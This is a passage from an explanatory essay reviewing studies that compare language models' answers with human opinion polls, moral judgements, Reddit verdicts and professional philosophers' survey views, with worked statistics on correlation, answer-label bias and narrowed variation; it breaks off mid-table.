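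The study summarized each model with six percentages: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over those of low status. The distance between a model's six percentages and people's can range from 0 to about 2.45. A distance of 0.6 is equivalent to a gap of roughly 25 percentage points on each preference, and only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, were closer than that.

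GPT-4o Mini had the worst match, largely because it turned preferences into rules. For example, it always spared humans over animals, whereas people sometimes spared the animals. Text-davinci-003 showed the same narrowing, and in both cases the model's answers could be far from people's overall and still match the majority's choice. But the models with the worst match also preferred sparing women and the young much more strongly than people did, so their percentages on those choices would seriously mislead anyone about how strongly people feel.

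The Llama models' responses weren't especially close to those of English speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human responses was 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. For most models, the number of people who speak a language was unrelated to how closely the model's responses matched theirs. So the tilt towards English-speaking countries found with GlobalOpinionQA doesn't appear here. The comparison is rough, though, because the human data are by country and the model data are by language, so the same Spanish translation is used for both Spain and Mexico.

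#### How much countries differ

A model might also treat countries as more alike than they are. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared survey answers from 55 countries on 19 moral issues, such as divorce and tax cheating, with the probabilities that models gave to statements like "In the United States abortion is always justifiable". The variance across countries was 0.075 for the survey scores and between 0.004 and 0.021 for the models' scores. The models were very small, with fewer than a billion parameters each, and some dated from 2019, so this result alone is weak evidence about current systems.

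Much larger models have the same fault in a milder form. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do things like flirt, kiss or read a newspaper in various situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict each society's average rating. The predicted differences between societies were less than half as large as the real ones. The models were also poor at predicting which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33, though they did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading.

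These answers are predictions of what people think, but they affect how to interpret comparisons between models' own answers and polls. If a model barely distinguishes between societies when asked to, its own view probably contains little information about any particular society.

### Whether the language of the question matters

A model that learned Russian from text written by Russians might give answers closer to Russian opinion when asked in Russian. Durmus and colleagues tested this by translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries.

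That result came from one model in 2023. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages, telling them to choose the option closest to their own view. Asking in another language instead of English shifted the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly brought them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. The match got slightly worse for three models and improved by 0.012 for Gemini.

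Those two results explain why the literature can seem contradictory. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language can significantly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) review earlier studies and conclude that changing the language does not consistently reduce the Western skew. Language clearly affects a model's answers, but whether it brings them closer to opinion in the relevant country seems to depend on the model and the questions.

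The political difference between answers in different languages also changes from topic to topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured where models place the political centre in 16 languages on 14 topics. The two languages furthest apart on one topic came closer together or swapped sides on others. A question asked in Arabic will probably get a somewhat different answer than it would in English, but there is little reason to treat that answer as what Arabic speakers think. Arabic speakers also disagree among themselves, and Eriksson and colleagues found that none of their four models reproduced the surveyed differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the prompts were in English or Arabic.

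### Do the scores measure opinions at all?

These comparisons assume that when a model assigns 60% probability to option A, it is responding to the option's content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on 43 models, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions are about facts such as the respondent's sex, whether they have health insurance, and whether they have given birth in the past 12 months.

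The models strongly tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. To remove this bias, the researchers asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Post-trained models' answers varied more but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched people best, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

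A model that spreads its answers evenly can score higher against a group whose opinions are more evenly divided. In the gun example, a model that put 25% on each option scored 0.83 against a public that split 40/30/20/10. Against a group that split 80/10/5/5, the same model would score 0.62. It would seem to represent the first group much better than the second, though its answers don't reflect any view about guns and would be the same for a question on an unrelated topic.

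Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then reran their analysis on the questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent it. Among income, political and religious groups, poorer people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most even answers. These are the same groups that the base models in OpinionQA had seemed to match best. The old and the widowed had the least even answers, so the models' apparent poor match with widowed people can be explained without assuming that the training text contained too little of their writing.

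For base models this seems to me close to decisive.

The criticism is weaker against post-trained models, and defenders of the method have some good replies. The census questions are an odd test, since a model has no sex and has never given birth, so scattered answers are about as reasonable as any. The rerun on opinion polls is more damaging. Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their own analysis with the options in different orders and found that the results held. That addresses the concern that models favor the option labeled A, but not the concern that they spread their answers evenly, because an even spread stays the same when the options are shuffled.

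Evenness also can't explain a model that puts 99% on a single option, as text-davinci-003 did. A strong preference for one letter could, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the apparent shift towards liberals is partly an artefact of such preferences. But in their own results, before they shuffled the options, three models didn't favour the groups with the most even answers: Llama 2 70B Chat and two post-trained Llama 3 models, the ones pretrained with the most computing power.

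It is less clear whether models still favor certain answer letters. *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger and post-trained models are usually less biased toward particular labels, but it tested them on benchmark questions, not polls. *GYROval* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that shuffling the options is still the only workable remedy when researchers can use a model only through a company's interface.

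Label bias is not the only formatting effect. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the scale, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the same questions. A ranking of countries based on one format could therefore change with another.

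A fair version of the OpinionQA comparison would shuffle the answer options and also score a baseline that chooses each option equally often. If a model doesn't score higher than this baseline for a group, its score isn't evidence that it has learned the group's opinions.

### Newer models

Models' answers still differ from national opinion. When asked in English with no country named, the four models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested gave answers between 0.31 and 0.36 away from the survey answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The researchers recorded one answer per question in each condition and compared it with the full spread of human answers, so part of that gap would remain even if a model always picked the most popular option. In the gun example, always answering "a great deal" gives a distance of 0.33. These distances therefore don't prove that the models misjudge majority opinion,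 and they can't show whether the models are better or worse than those of 2023.

The resemblance to English-speaking countries has also lasted. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate everyday behaviour without naming any society, which is close to asking for the models' own views. They then compared these ratings with each model's predictions for 90 named societies. The prediction for the United States was the closest for three of the models and the second closest for the fourth, and those for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were close too. But when they compared the same ratings with people's survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90. By default, then, these models answer much as they predict Americans would, and those predictions are not especially accurate. The models gave ratings on a numerical scale instead of choosing lettered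 options, so a preference for the letter A can't explain the resemblance.

Wedgwood and colleagues found indirect evidence for the same default. When they asked GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from a given country would answer, its fit improved by 0.073 on average, but by 0.025 or less for each of the United States, Canada and Great Britain. They think this is because the model's usual answers need less adjustment for those countries.

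The lean towards Democrats also appears in newer work, but it is easy to change. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reran the OpinionQA comparison on models its researchers had trained further. Each model's score for Democrats minus its score for Republicans was almost zero after training on right-leaning economic material and 0.073 after training on left-leaning material. If a modest amount of further training can remove the lean, its size in any given model is better evidence of choices made late in development than of the balance of opinion in the text the model first learned from.

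On some subjects, the models' answers do not resemble those of the United States. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 divisive UN General Assembly resolutions. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, the United States was furthest from all four models. Russia was closest to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and France was closest to DeepSeek. The researchers explain that the models often endorsed broad humanitarian or arms-control principles that the US government had rejected as part of a larger package. Governments cast the UN votes, so the American public may well be closer to the models than US diplomats are.

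## Agreement with people on moral cases, and what it hides

Psychologists who study moral judgement usually describe something a person did and ask how wrong it was. On these questions, models can appear to match people almost perfectly. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 464 scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or pulling someone out of the way of a car. After being shown 16 other scenarios as examples, GPT-3.5 rated each of the 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 (the maximum is 1) with the average ratings of the people in the original studies.

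The researchers had doubted that a language model could do this. They checked that GPT-3.5 hadn't memorised the scenarios. In one of the five datasets, they found correlations above 0.93 across genders and age groups. They called the result an anecdote and advised other psychologists to let a model's answers shift their expectations only slightly.

### What a high correlation leaves out

Write x for people's average rating of a scenario, y for the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages of these over all the scenarios. The correlation is

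r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation measures how close the pairs of ratings come to lying on a straight line, and it is 1 whenever they lie exactly on a rising line, however steep. Suppose people's average ratings of four acts are 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model rates the same acts 1, 3, 5 and 7. The top of the fraction is 10 and the bottom is √(5 × 20), also 10, so the correlation is 1. But the model's ratings differ from people's by 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average of one point, and it gives the highest possible rating to an act that people rate only a little above the middle.

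Matthew Grizzard and colleagues reported much the same pattern in 2025, in a preregistered reply, for which they had fixed their analysis plan beforehand. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 situations, and the researchers compared their average ratings with those of GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 in the original study. The correlations were again very high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

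Across the 60 situations, one model also gave only 9 different ratings and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The comparison is partly unfair, because an average over many people can be a fraction, while one person using a nine-point scale can give at most nine different ratings. The lack of variety still matters to anyone who uses the model's rating to estimate the human average, because the model gave identical scores to situations that people rated quite differently.

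Clumping like this hardly lowers a correlation if the scenarios range from cruelty to heroism. Suppose people's average ratings, on a scale from −4 to 4, are −3.5, −3, −2.5 and −2 for four bad acts and 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 for four good ones. A model that rates every bad act −3 and every good act 3 has a correlation of 0.98 with people, even though its ratings don't show which bad act is worst.

Some of the mismatch is easy to correct. In the four-act example, adding 3 to the model's rating and halving the result gives people's average exactly. A researcher needs human ratings of some scenarios to find such a correction, and it works less well when the correlation is below 1. After the best straight-line correction, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the spread of the human averages. This is 31% of the spread at a correlation of 0.95 and 24% at 0.97, much more than one might expect from correlations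 so close to 1.

Dillion returned to the question with other colleagues. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans, a sample representative by age, gender and ethnicity, rate 72 of the original scenarios and 72 new ones. The correlations ran from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. On the new scenarios alone they were between 0.89 and 0.95, so memorised scenarios can't account for much of the agreement. (Other researchers have found larger effects from rewording the scenarios, which is a separate dispute.)

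They also replied to the charge that the models' ratings differ from people's. When they split their human sample into random halves, the halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on the nine-point scale, and a standard statistical test detected the difference every time. The test is therefore too strict to establish that a model's ratings are out of line with people's.

That is a fair criticism of counting statistically detectable gaps, but it doesn't apply to the size of the gaps. GPT-5's average squared error was 1.00, a typical miss of about 1 point, and that of Qwen-3-32B, an open model, was 0.57, a typical miss of about 0.75 points. Those figures give extra weight to large misses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.23, but the models seem to have been considerably further from people than the two halves of the sample were from each other. GPT-5 had the highest correlation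 of the four models but a larger squared error than Qwen, so which of the two looks more human depends on the measure.

Dillion and colleagues also found that GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen were on average neither harsher nor kinder than people. This doesn't rule out the pattern in Grizzard's study, because a model that is too harsh on bad acts and too kind to good ones can still match people on average.

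The type of question also matters. The same researchers asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the average answers of people in 32 countries to 36 questions about family and gender roles, and its estimates correlated with the real averages at only 0.60. This task was harder in several ways, since the model had to distinguish between countries. But the questions also lacked extreme cases such as murders and rescues, which can raise a correlation by widening the range of answers.

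### Loyalty, and whether larger models come closer

In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, though people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suspected that models are worse at matching people's judgments when intuitions compete, as when loyalty to a team conflicts with good sportsmanship.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in much newer models. The study used 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour. Psychologists had written them to test moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral intuitions rest on separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the behaviour for a 2015 paper, and Kirgis had 21 models from six companies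 rate it on the same five-point scale.

The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as Americans did. The largest gap was on loyalty violations, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models rated these acts as less wrong than people did, and OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings. The models were also more lenient than people about violations of authority and sanctity, and stricter about care, fairness and liberty. Moral foundations researchers associate that profile with American liberals. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for, but the study couldn't test this.

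For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American baseline. This finding is less certain than the one about loyalty because it comes from a two-dimensional map of the ratings rather than a direct test. Kirgis also warns that it depends on a small set of questions and one human sample.

There is also evidence in the other direction. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 versions of various models up to 10,000 dilemmas each about self-driving cars and measured how far the pattern of their choices was from that of people in the Moral Machine experiment. The distance D fell with the number of parameters S, a measure of a model's size, roughly as

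D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Models ten times larger are about 21% closer to people in their moral judgments, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained around half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

These results are compatible. Takemoto's smallest model has 0.27 billion parameters, far fewer than any model Kirgis tested, and learning not to answer erratically would bring a model that small closer to almost any human baseline. Dilemmas about whom a car should hit also leave out most of the kinds of cases where Kirgis found differences, such as betraying a team or disobeying a father. The two studies also compared models with different groups of people. A model whose views shifted towards those of young, educated internet users could move closer to the Moral Machine's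 volunteers and further from Kirgis's representative sample of Americans.

The direction of the error is more useful than the trend for learning what Americans think, because it makes a model's harsh rating of a disloyal act better evidence of their views than a lenient rating.

### Verdicts on clear cases

Many readers only want to know whether people would call an act wrong and don't need a rating to the nearest point. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about curated scenarios.

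*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 items from ETHICS, a large collection of short moral cases. A fifth of the items are about whether an everyday act is wrong. The rest are about whether an excuse is reasonable, whether someone deserves what they expect, which of two outcomes is better, or whether a person shows a certain character trait. Three people from a pool of five, who shared a broadly Central European background, judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority on 88 to 89% of the items.

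The people agreed with one another at a rate of 0.881, which looks like the models' figures but measures something different. It is how often a given pair of the three people gave the same verdict, while the models' figures are for agreement with the majority. With three people and two possible verdicts, a rate of 0.881 means that all three agreed on about 82% of the items. Each person therefore matched the majority about 94% of the time, counting their own vote. A fourth person from the same pool who agreed with each of the others at the usual rate, and sided with the majority in between half and two thirds of the split cases, would match the majority on about 88 to 90% of items. So on these cases a model was about as good a guide to the majority as one more person would have been.

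That is fairly strong evidence. If a model gives the majority's verdict 89% of the time whichever way the majority leans, the likelihood ratio is 0.89/0.11, or about 8. Someone who began with even odds about what most of this pool of people thought would end up 89% confident that the majority shared the model's verdict.

But few people begin with even odds on a clear case. Anyone who reads that a man stole a car can guess what others will think. If they were already 95% sure, a ratio of 8 raises that to a little over 99%. The model's verdict is reliable here mainly because the question is easy. There is no reason to expect the same 89% on cases where people are unsure what others think. Even within this test, the three models matched the majority on 91 to 94% of cases of everyday wrongdoing, but on only 82 to 88% of questions about what people deserve.

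In one of those questions, a man says he deserves good advertising from a customer because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people rated this expectation reasonable, while all three leading models rated it unreasonable. Machidon and colleagues suggest that the people saw a recommendation as a fair return for a good truck, whereas the models applied a standard closer to formal entitlement.

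The three models tended to make the same mistakes. They agreed with one another at a rate of 0.912, more often than people agreed with one another. If each model missed the human majority on about 11% of items and their misses were independent, they would have agreed on only about 80%. The actual figure implies that when one model departed from the majority, a second departed with it about 61% of the time. Asking a second leading model is therefore a weak check on the first, because it will often repeat the first model's mistake about what people think.

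### Cases on which people disagree

A single verdict can't show how divided people are. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) includes a dilemma in which smugglers will spare a company's staff if someone hands over one employee. On a scale from 1 to 7, 29.7% of the human participants gave the handover the lowest rating, and 33% rated it 5, 6 or 7. ChatGPT rated it 2 and Claude Sonnet rated it 3. Neither rating is unreasonable, but they don't show that a third of the participants rated the act above the midpoint.

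The largest source of disputed everyday cases is a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict from their own lives and commenters decide who was at fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models, all now out of date, and compared their verdicts with that of the top-rated comment. The human verdicts come only from people who comment on one English-language forum, and they usually sided with the poster, with 76.4% of verdicts finding the other party at fault and the poster not.

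A program that always returned that verdict would be right 76.4% of the time. Sachdeva and van Nuenen therefore measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 agreed with Reddit more than any other model did, at 0.34. When they ran GPT-4 on the same posts twice, its two sets of verdicts agreed at 0.85, so most of its disagreement with Reddit was consistent between runs. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases.

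The seven models were more informative together than individually. For each of the two most common verdicts, the share of commenters who gave it rose with the number of models that gave it, most steeply between three and five models. How much models disagree can therefore be a sign of how much people disagree, which a single verdict cannot show.

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured the split directly, using later posts from the same forum. To keep models from recognising the posts, they had GPT-4o-mini retell each one and kept only the 7.2% that no longer resembled the forum at all, which left 1,618 dilemmas. They asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it, about 32 on average. They then compared the shares of human and model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of commenters found it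 acceptable and a model called it acceptable in 90% of its answers, the gap was 0.30.

The best individual models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 0.25, and the Claude models had a gap of 0.28. Drawing the answers from a "council" of different models reduced the gap to 0.22. The models' answers were close to people's where at least 90% of the commenters agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the council.

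It would be easy to conclude that models lose track of what people think when a case gets difficult. But, as with the poll scores, a model that always gave the majority's verdict would show the same rise:

| Commenters on the majority side | Gap if the model always gives the majority verdict | Gap if it always gives the minority verdict | Gap if it gives each verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
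| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

A gap of 0.34 on nearly even dilemmas is smaller than the gap such a model would have. The bottom row also shows that the measure reveals little about which side a model takes. When 55% of people hold a view, a model that always sides with them scores almost the same as one that always sides against them. Russo and colleagues therefore have good evidence that models understate disagreement, the same narrowing that other researchers found in poems and metaphors. But their results don't establish whether a model's verdict on a disputed case matches the majority view.

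The council's advantage is also limited, because it depends on members leaning different ways, which makes their combined answers more mixed. They lean different ways because companies trained them differently, and any resemblance to the way commenters divide is partly luck. A council of models that agree as closely as the three in Machidon's test would have much less disagreement.

Models may still have information about how people disagree. Dillion and colleagues found that repeated ratings from one model were a poor stand-in for human disagreement, but that asking directly for the spread of people's answers generally worked better. A model asked this way is predicting people's answers rather than giving its own view.

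### Why people reach the verdict

A reader may also take a model's explanation of its verdict as a sample of how people think about the case. Machidon and colleagues tested this by having people and models choose their reasons from fixed lists. The list for everyday wrongs had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect, and people and models could choose several. The researchers compared two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If one person cites harm and promises, and another cites harm and respect, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

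| Reasons for the verdict | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In the last two rows each person or model chose a single reason, and the figures show how often two choices were the same.

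Machidon and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that models and people differ deeply, despite agreeing on verdicts. For the principles, that seems too strong. An overlap of 0.350 sounds low, but people only reached 0.420 with each other, and the last column includes four smaller open models along with the leading ones. People who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why, so no single explanation could represent them all. The overlap of 0.687 between the leading models is more striking, because it shows that their reasons vary less than people's do.

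The reasons the models chose are better evidence. One item asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?", and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has nothing to do with how one pays a toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9% of their choices), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people gave a principle for these items, they most often cited promise-keeping, which the models cited much less. A reader of the models' explanations would think that people care less about promises, and more about respect and harm, than these people did.

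Russo and colleagues found a similar concentration in free text. They sorted the reasons that commenters and models gave into 60 values. The ten values that models cited most made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, while the commenters' top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so the models largely matched commenters in which values they cited most, but not in how often they cited them. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

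When the researchers told models which values to weigh, sampled in proportion to how often commenters had cited them on similar topics, the average gap in verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8. The models' narrow set of values may therefore partly explain why their verdicts were too uniform. But this method doesn't make the models an independent source on public opinion, because it feeds them what people had already said.

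Models' answers sometimes leave out the detail that decides a moral case. In one post that Sachdeva and van Nuenen studied, someone refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for their anxious 18-year-old sister. The top-rated comment condemned the refusal because the sister's future was at stake and this was the wrong time to teach her confidence. Most of the models' answers balanced her need for support against her need to face her fears, as if this were an ordinary purchase. Two of the seven models still gave the same verdict as the commenter.

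Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a more controlled design to examine people's beliefs about motives. In their scenario, a hospital doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. For an earlier study, 125 people in one group and 742 in another had each read one of these versions and rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave five models the same task and told them to answer as a German of a certain age and gender.

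The models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's character. Correlations with people's averages in the smaller group were between 0.90 and 0.95, but each is calculated from only four averages and hides some large errors. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92, yet it rated the doctor who stayed silent and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

The results for motives were different. The table shows the change in average rating when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, again for the smaller group.

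| Rating of the doctor | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of the doctor for speaking up and credited the doctor with a sense of duty. But they didn't think the doctor was any more eager to help others, and they were somewhat more inclined to suspect malice. Every model rated the doctor who spoke up as more helpful. With only 125 people, the true human change in helpfulness could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5, so Llama's change of +0.65 may be close to it. The other four models' changes, all +1.74 or more, are clearly too large.

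A linear correction like the one that works for the moral ratings can't fix this, because it would have to turn a large increase into no change while leaving the other ratings intact. Wu and Dreher tested one scenario in one language and didn't preregister their analysis, so the result may not extend to other ambiguous acts. But a doctor who asked one of these models how colleagues would react would get an overly favorable answer. The model could correctly predict that they would think more highly of someone who reported the fraud, without mentioning that some of them would suspect a grudge.

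## Models compared with professional philosophers

Philosophers have written far more than the general public about trolley cases, free will and the basis of morality. A model trained on that writing might therefore match their opinions even where it misjudges other people's. Researchers can check this because philosophers have surveyed one another in unusual detail.

### The PhilPapers surveys

In autumn 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 colleagues to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. They invited people who worked in philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who had published in English. Of the survey's 100 questions, everyone received the same 40 and at least 10 of the other 60. For each question, respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it, combine several answers, write in their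 own or say they were undecided.

On the trolley problem, 63% of the philosophers thought one ought to switch the trolley, 13% thought one ought not to, and 23% gave another response. On the footbridge case, 56% were against pushing the man, 22% were for it, and 22% gave another response. Sixty-two percent favoured moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 26% favoured anti-realism. On eating meat, 48% thought it ordinarily permissible, and 45% took a vegetarian or vegan position.

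Of the philosophers who took a side on the footbridge case, 72% rejected pushing the man, as did most of the models tested in 2025. On this case, the models' answers were closer to the philosophers' than to those of visitors to Awad and colleagues' website, who were evenly split. One might expect this if the models had learned about the case from philosophical writing.

What philosophers write can be a poor guide to what they think. With their first survey, in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers ran a *metasurvey*, which asked philosophers to estimate how their colleagues would answer. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014) reports that the estimates were quite inaccurate. Its example is a hypothetical author who plans an article assuming that most philosophers reject the analytic–synthetic distinction, when a large majority accept it. This is the distinction between sentences that are true because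 of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine's attack on it is one of the most famous arguments of the twentieth century, so a reader could easily conclude that he had persuaded most philosophers. In 2020, 62% of philosophers accepted the distinction and 26% rejected it.

A model that learned the profession's reputation from text could make the same mistake as that author. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-technology researchers inspired by the PhilPapers surveys, suggests that social media or a few dominant voices can give a field a false picture of its own views. These influences would also affect the text that models learn from.

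### Asking models for their own views

An informal test in January 2025 put the survey's 40 main questions to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2. The prompt asked each model how it would answer if it had opinions on them. In the table, zombies are imaginary beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take a second, smaller prize as well. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the smaller one behind.

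| View | Philosophers who accept or lean towards it | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| One ought to switch the trolley | 63% | 5 of 5 |
| Moral realism | 62% | 5 of 5 |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59% | 5 of 5 |
| The mind is physical | 52% | 5 of 5 |
| Zombies are conceivable but impossible | 37% | 5 of 5 |
| Take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem | 31% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave the same answer to 24 of the 40 questions, counting a hedged answer as the view it leans towards. Each time, it was also the most common answer among philosophers. But the models' agreement did not show how many philosophers held the view. On 8 of the 24 questions, fewer than half did. For example, all four models said that the meaning of life is subjective. 33% of philosophers agree, while 32% think it is objective.

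The four models were a much less reliable guide to philosophers' views when they disagreed with one another. On ten other questions, exactly three of the four gave the same answer, and on six of these the three chose a view less popular among philosophers. Philosophers were closely divided on most of the six. The exception was whether laws of nature only describe regular patterns, where three models said they do but philosophers reject that view by 54% to 31%.

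The survey's results had been online for years, so models may have learned them. A model that had could repeat the leading answers without being able to identify the leading view on a question nobody has surveyed, which would make the record less useful. In at least one case, though, a model seems to have relied on a view's reputation instead. Grok-2 rejected the analytic–synthetic distinction on the grounds that it is "often seen as problematic or unclear", which is true of the literature, but only a quarter of the profession rejects the distinction.

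The models' answers to Newcomb's problem were further from expert opinion than they appear in the table. Among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, who specialise in problems like this, 73% would take both boxes and 21% would take one. The models may have learned to take one box from some online communities where that answer is popular and the problem is often discussed.

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University, also gave the survey to several leading models. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* summarizes his findings without figures. The models often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree, even though their developers market some of them as ideological opposites. Freeborn thought their answers resembled the beliefs of Bayesian rationalists, who try to reason with explicit probabilities, and effective altruists, who try to do as much good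 as possible with limited resources. He also noticed that the models preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat. Philosophers are evenly divided on that question, so the models differ from them less than it might seem.

Freeborn warns that a model's stance may change under conversational pressure. A reader's comment on *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) describes an example. GPT-5 defended moral realism and Claude Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism, and the reader pasted each model's answers into the other's conversation until Opus conceded. This is only one exchange, but it suggests that the unanimous realism of January 2025 didn't carry over to every later model, and that a model's view on such a question can depend on the arguments it was just given.

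### Models answering as 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether persona answers can show how philosophers' views divide. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers from the website PhilPeople, along with their public answers to the 100 survey questions. They then told each model that it was a philosopher with a certain institution, doctorate, specialisms and interests, and asked it the same questions. The seven models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained further on philosophers' answers.

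The researchers scored each answer on an evenly spaced five-point scale from 0 ("reject") to 1 ("accept") and calculated the variance of the answers to each question. They also calculated the correlation between each view and each feature of a profile, such as a specialism.

| Source of answers | Average variance per question | Strongest correlation between profile and view |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 0.062 | 0.29 |
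| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 0.71 |
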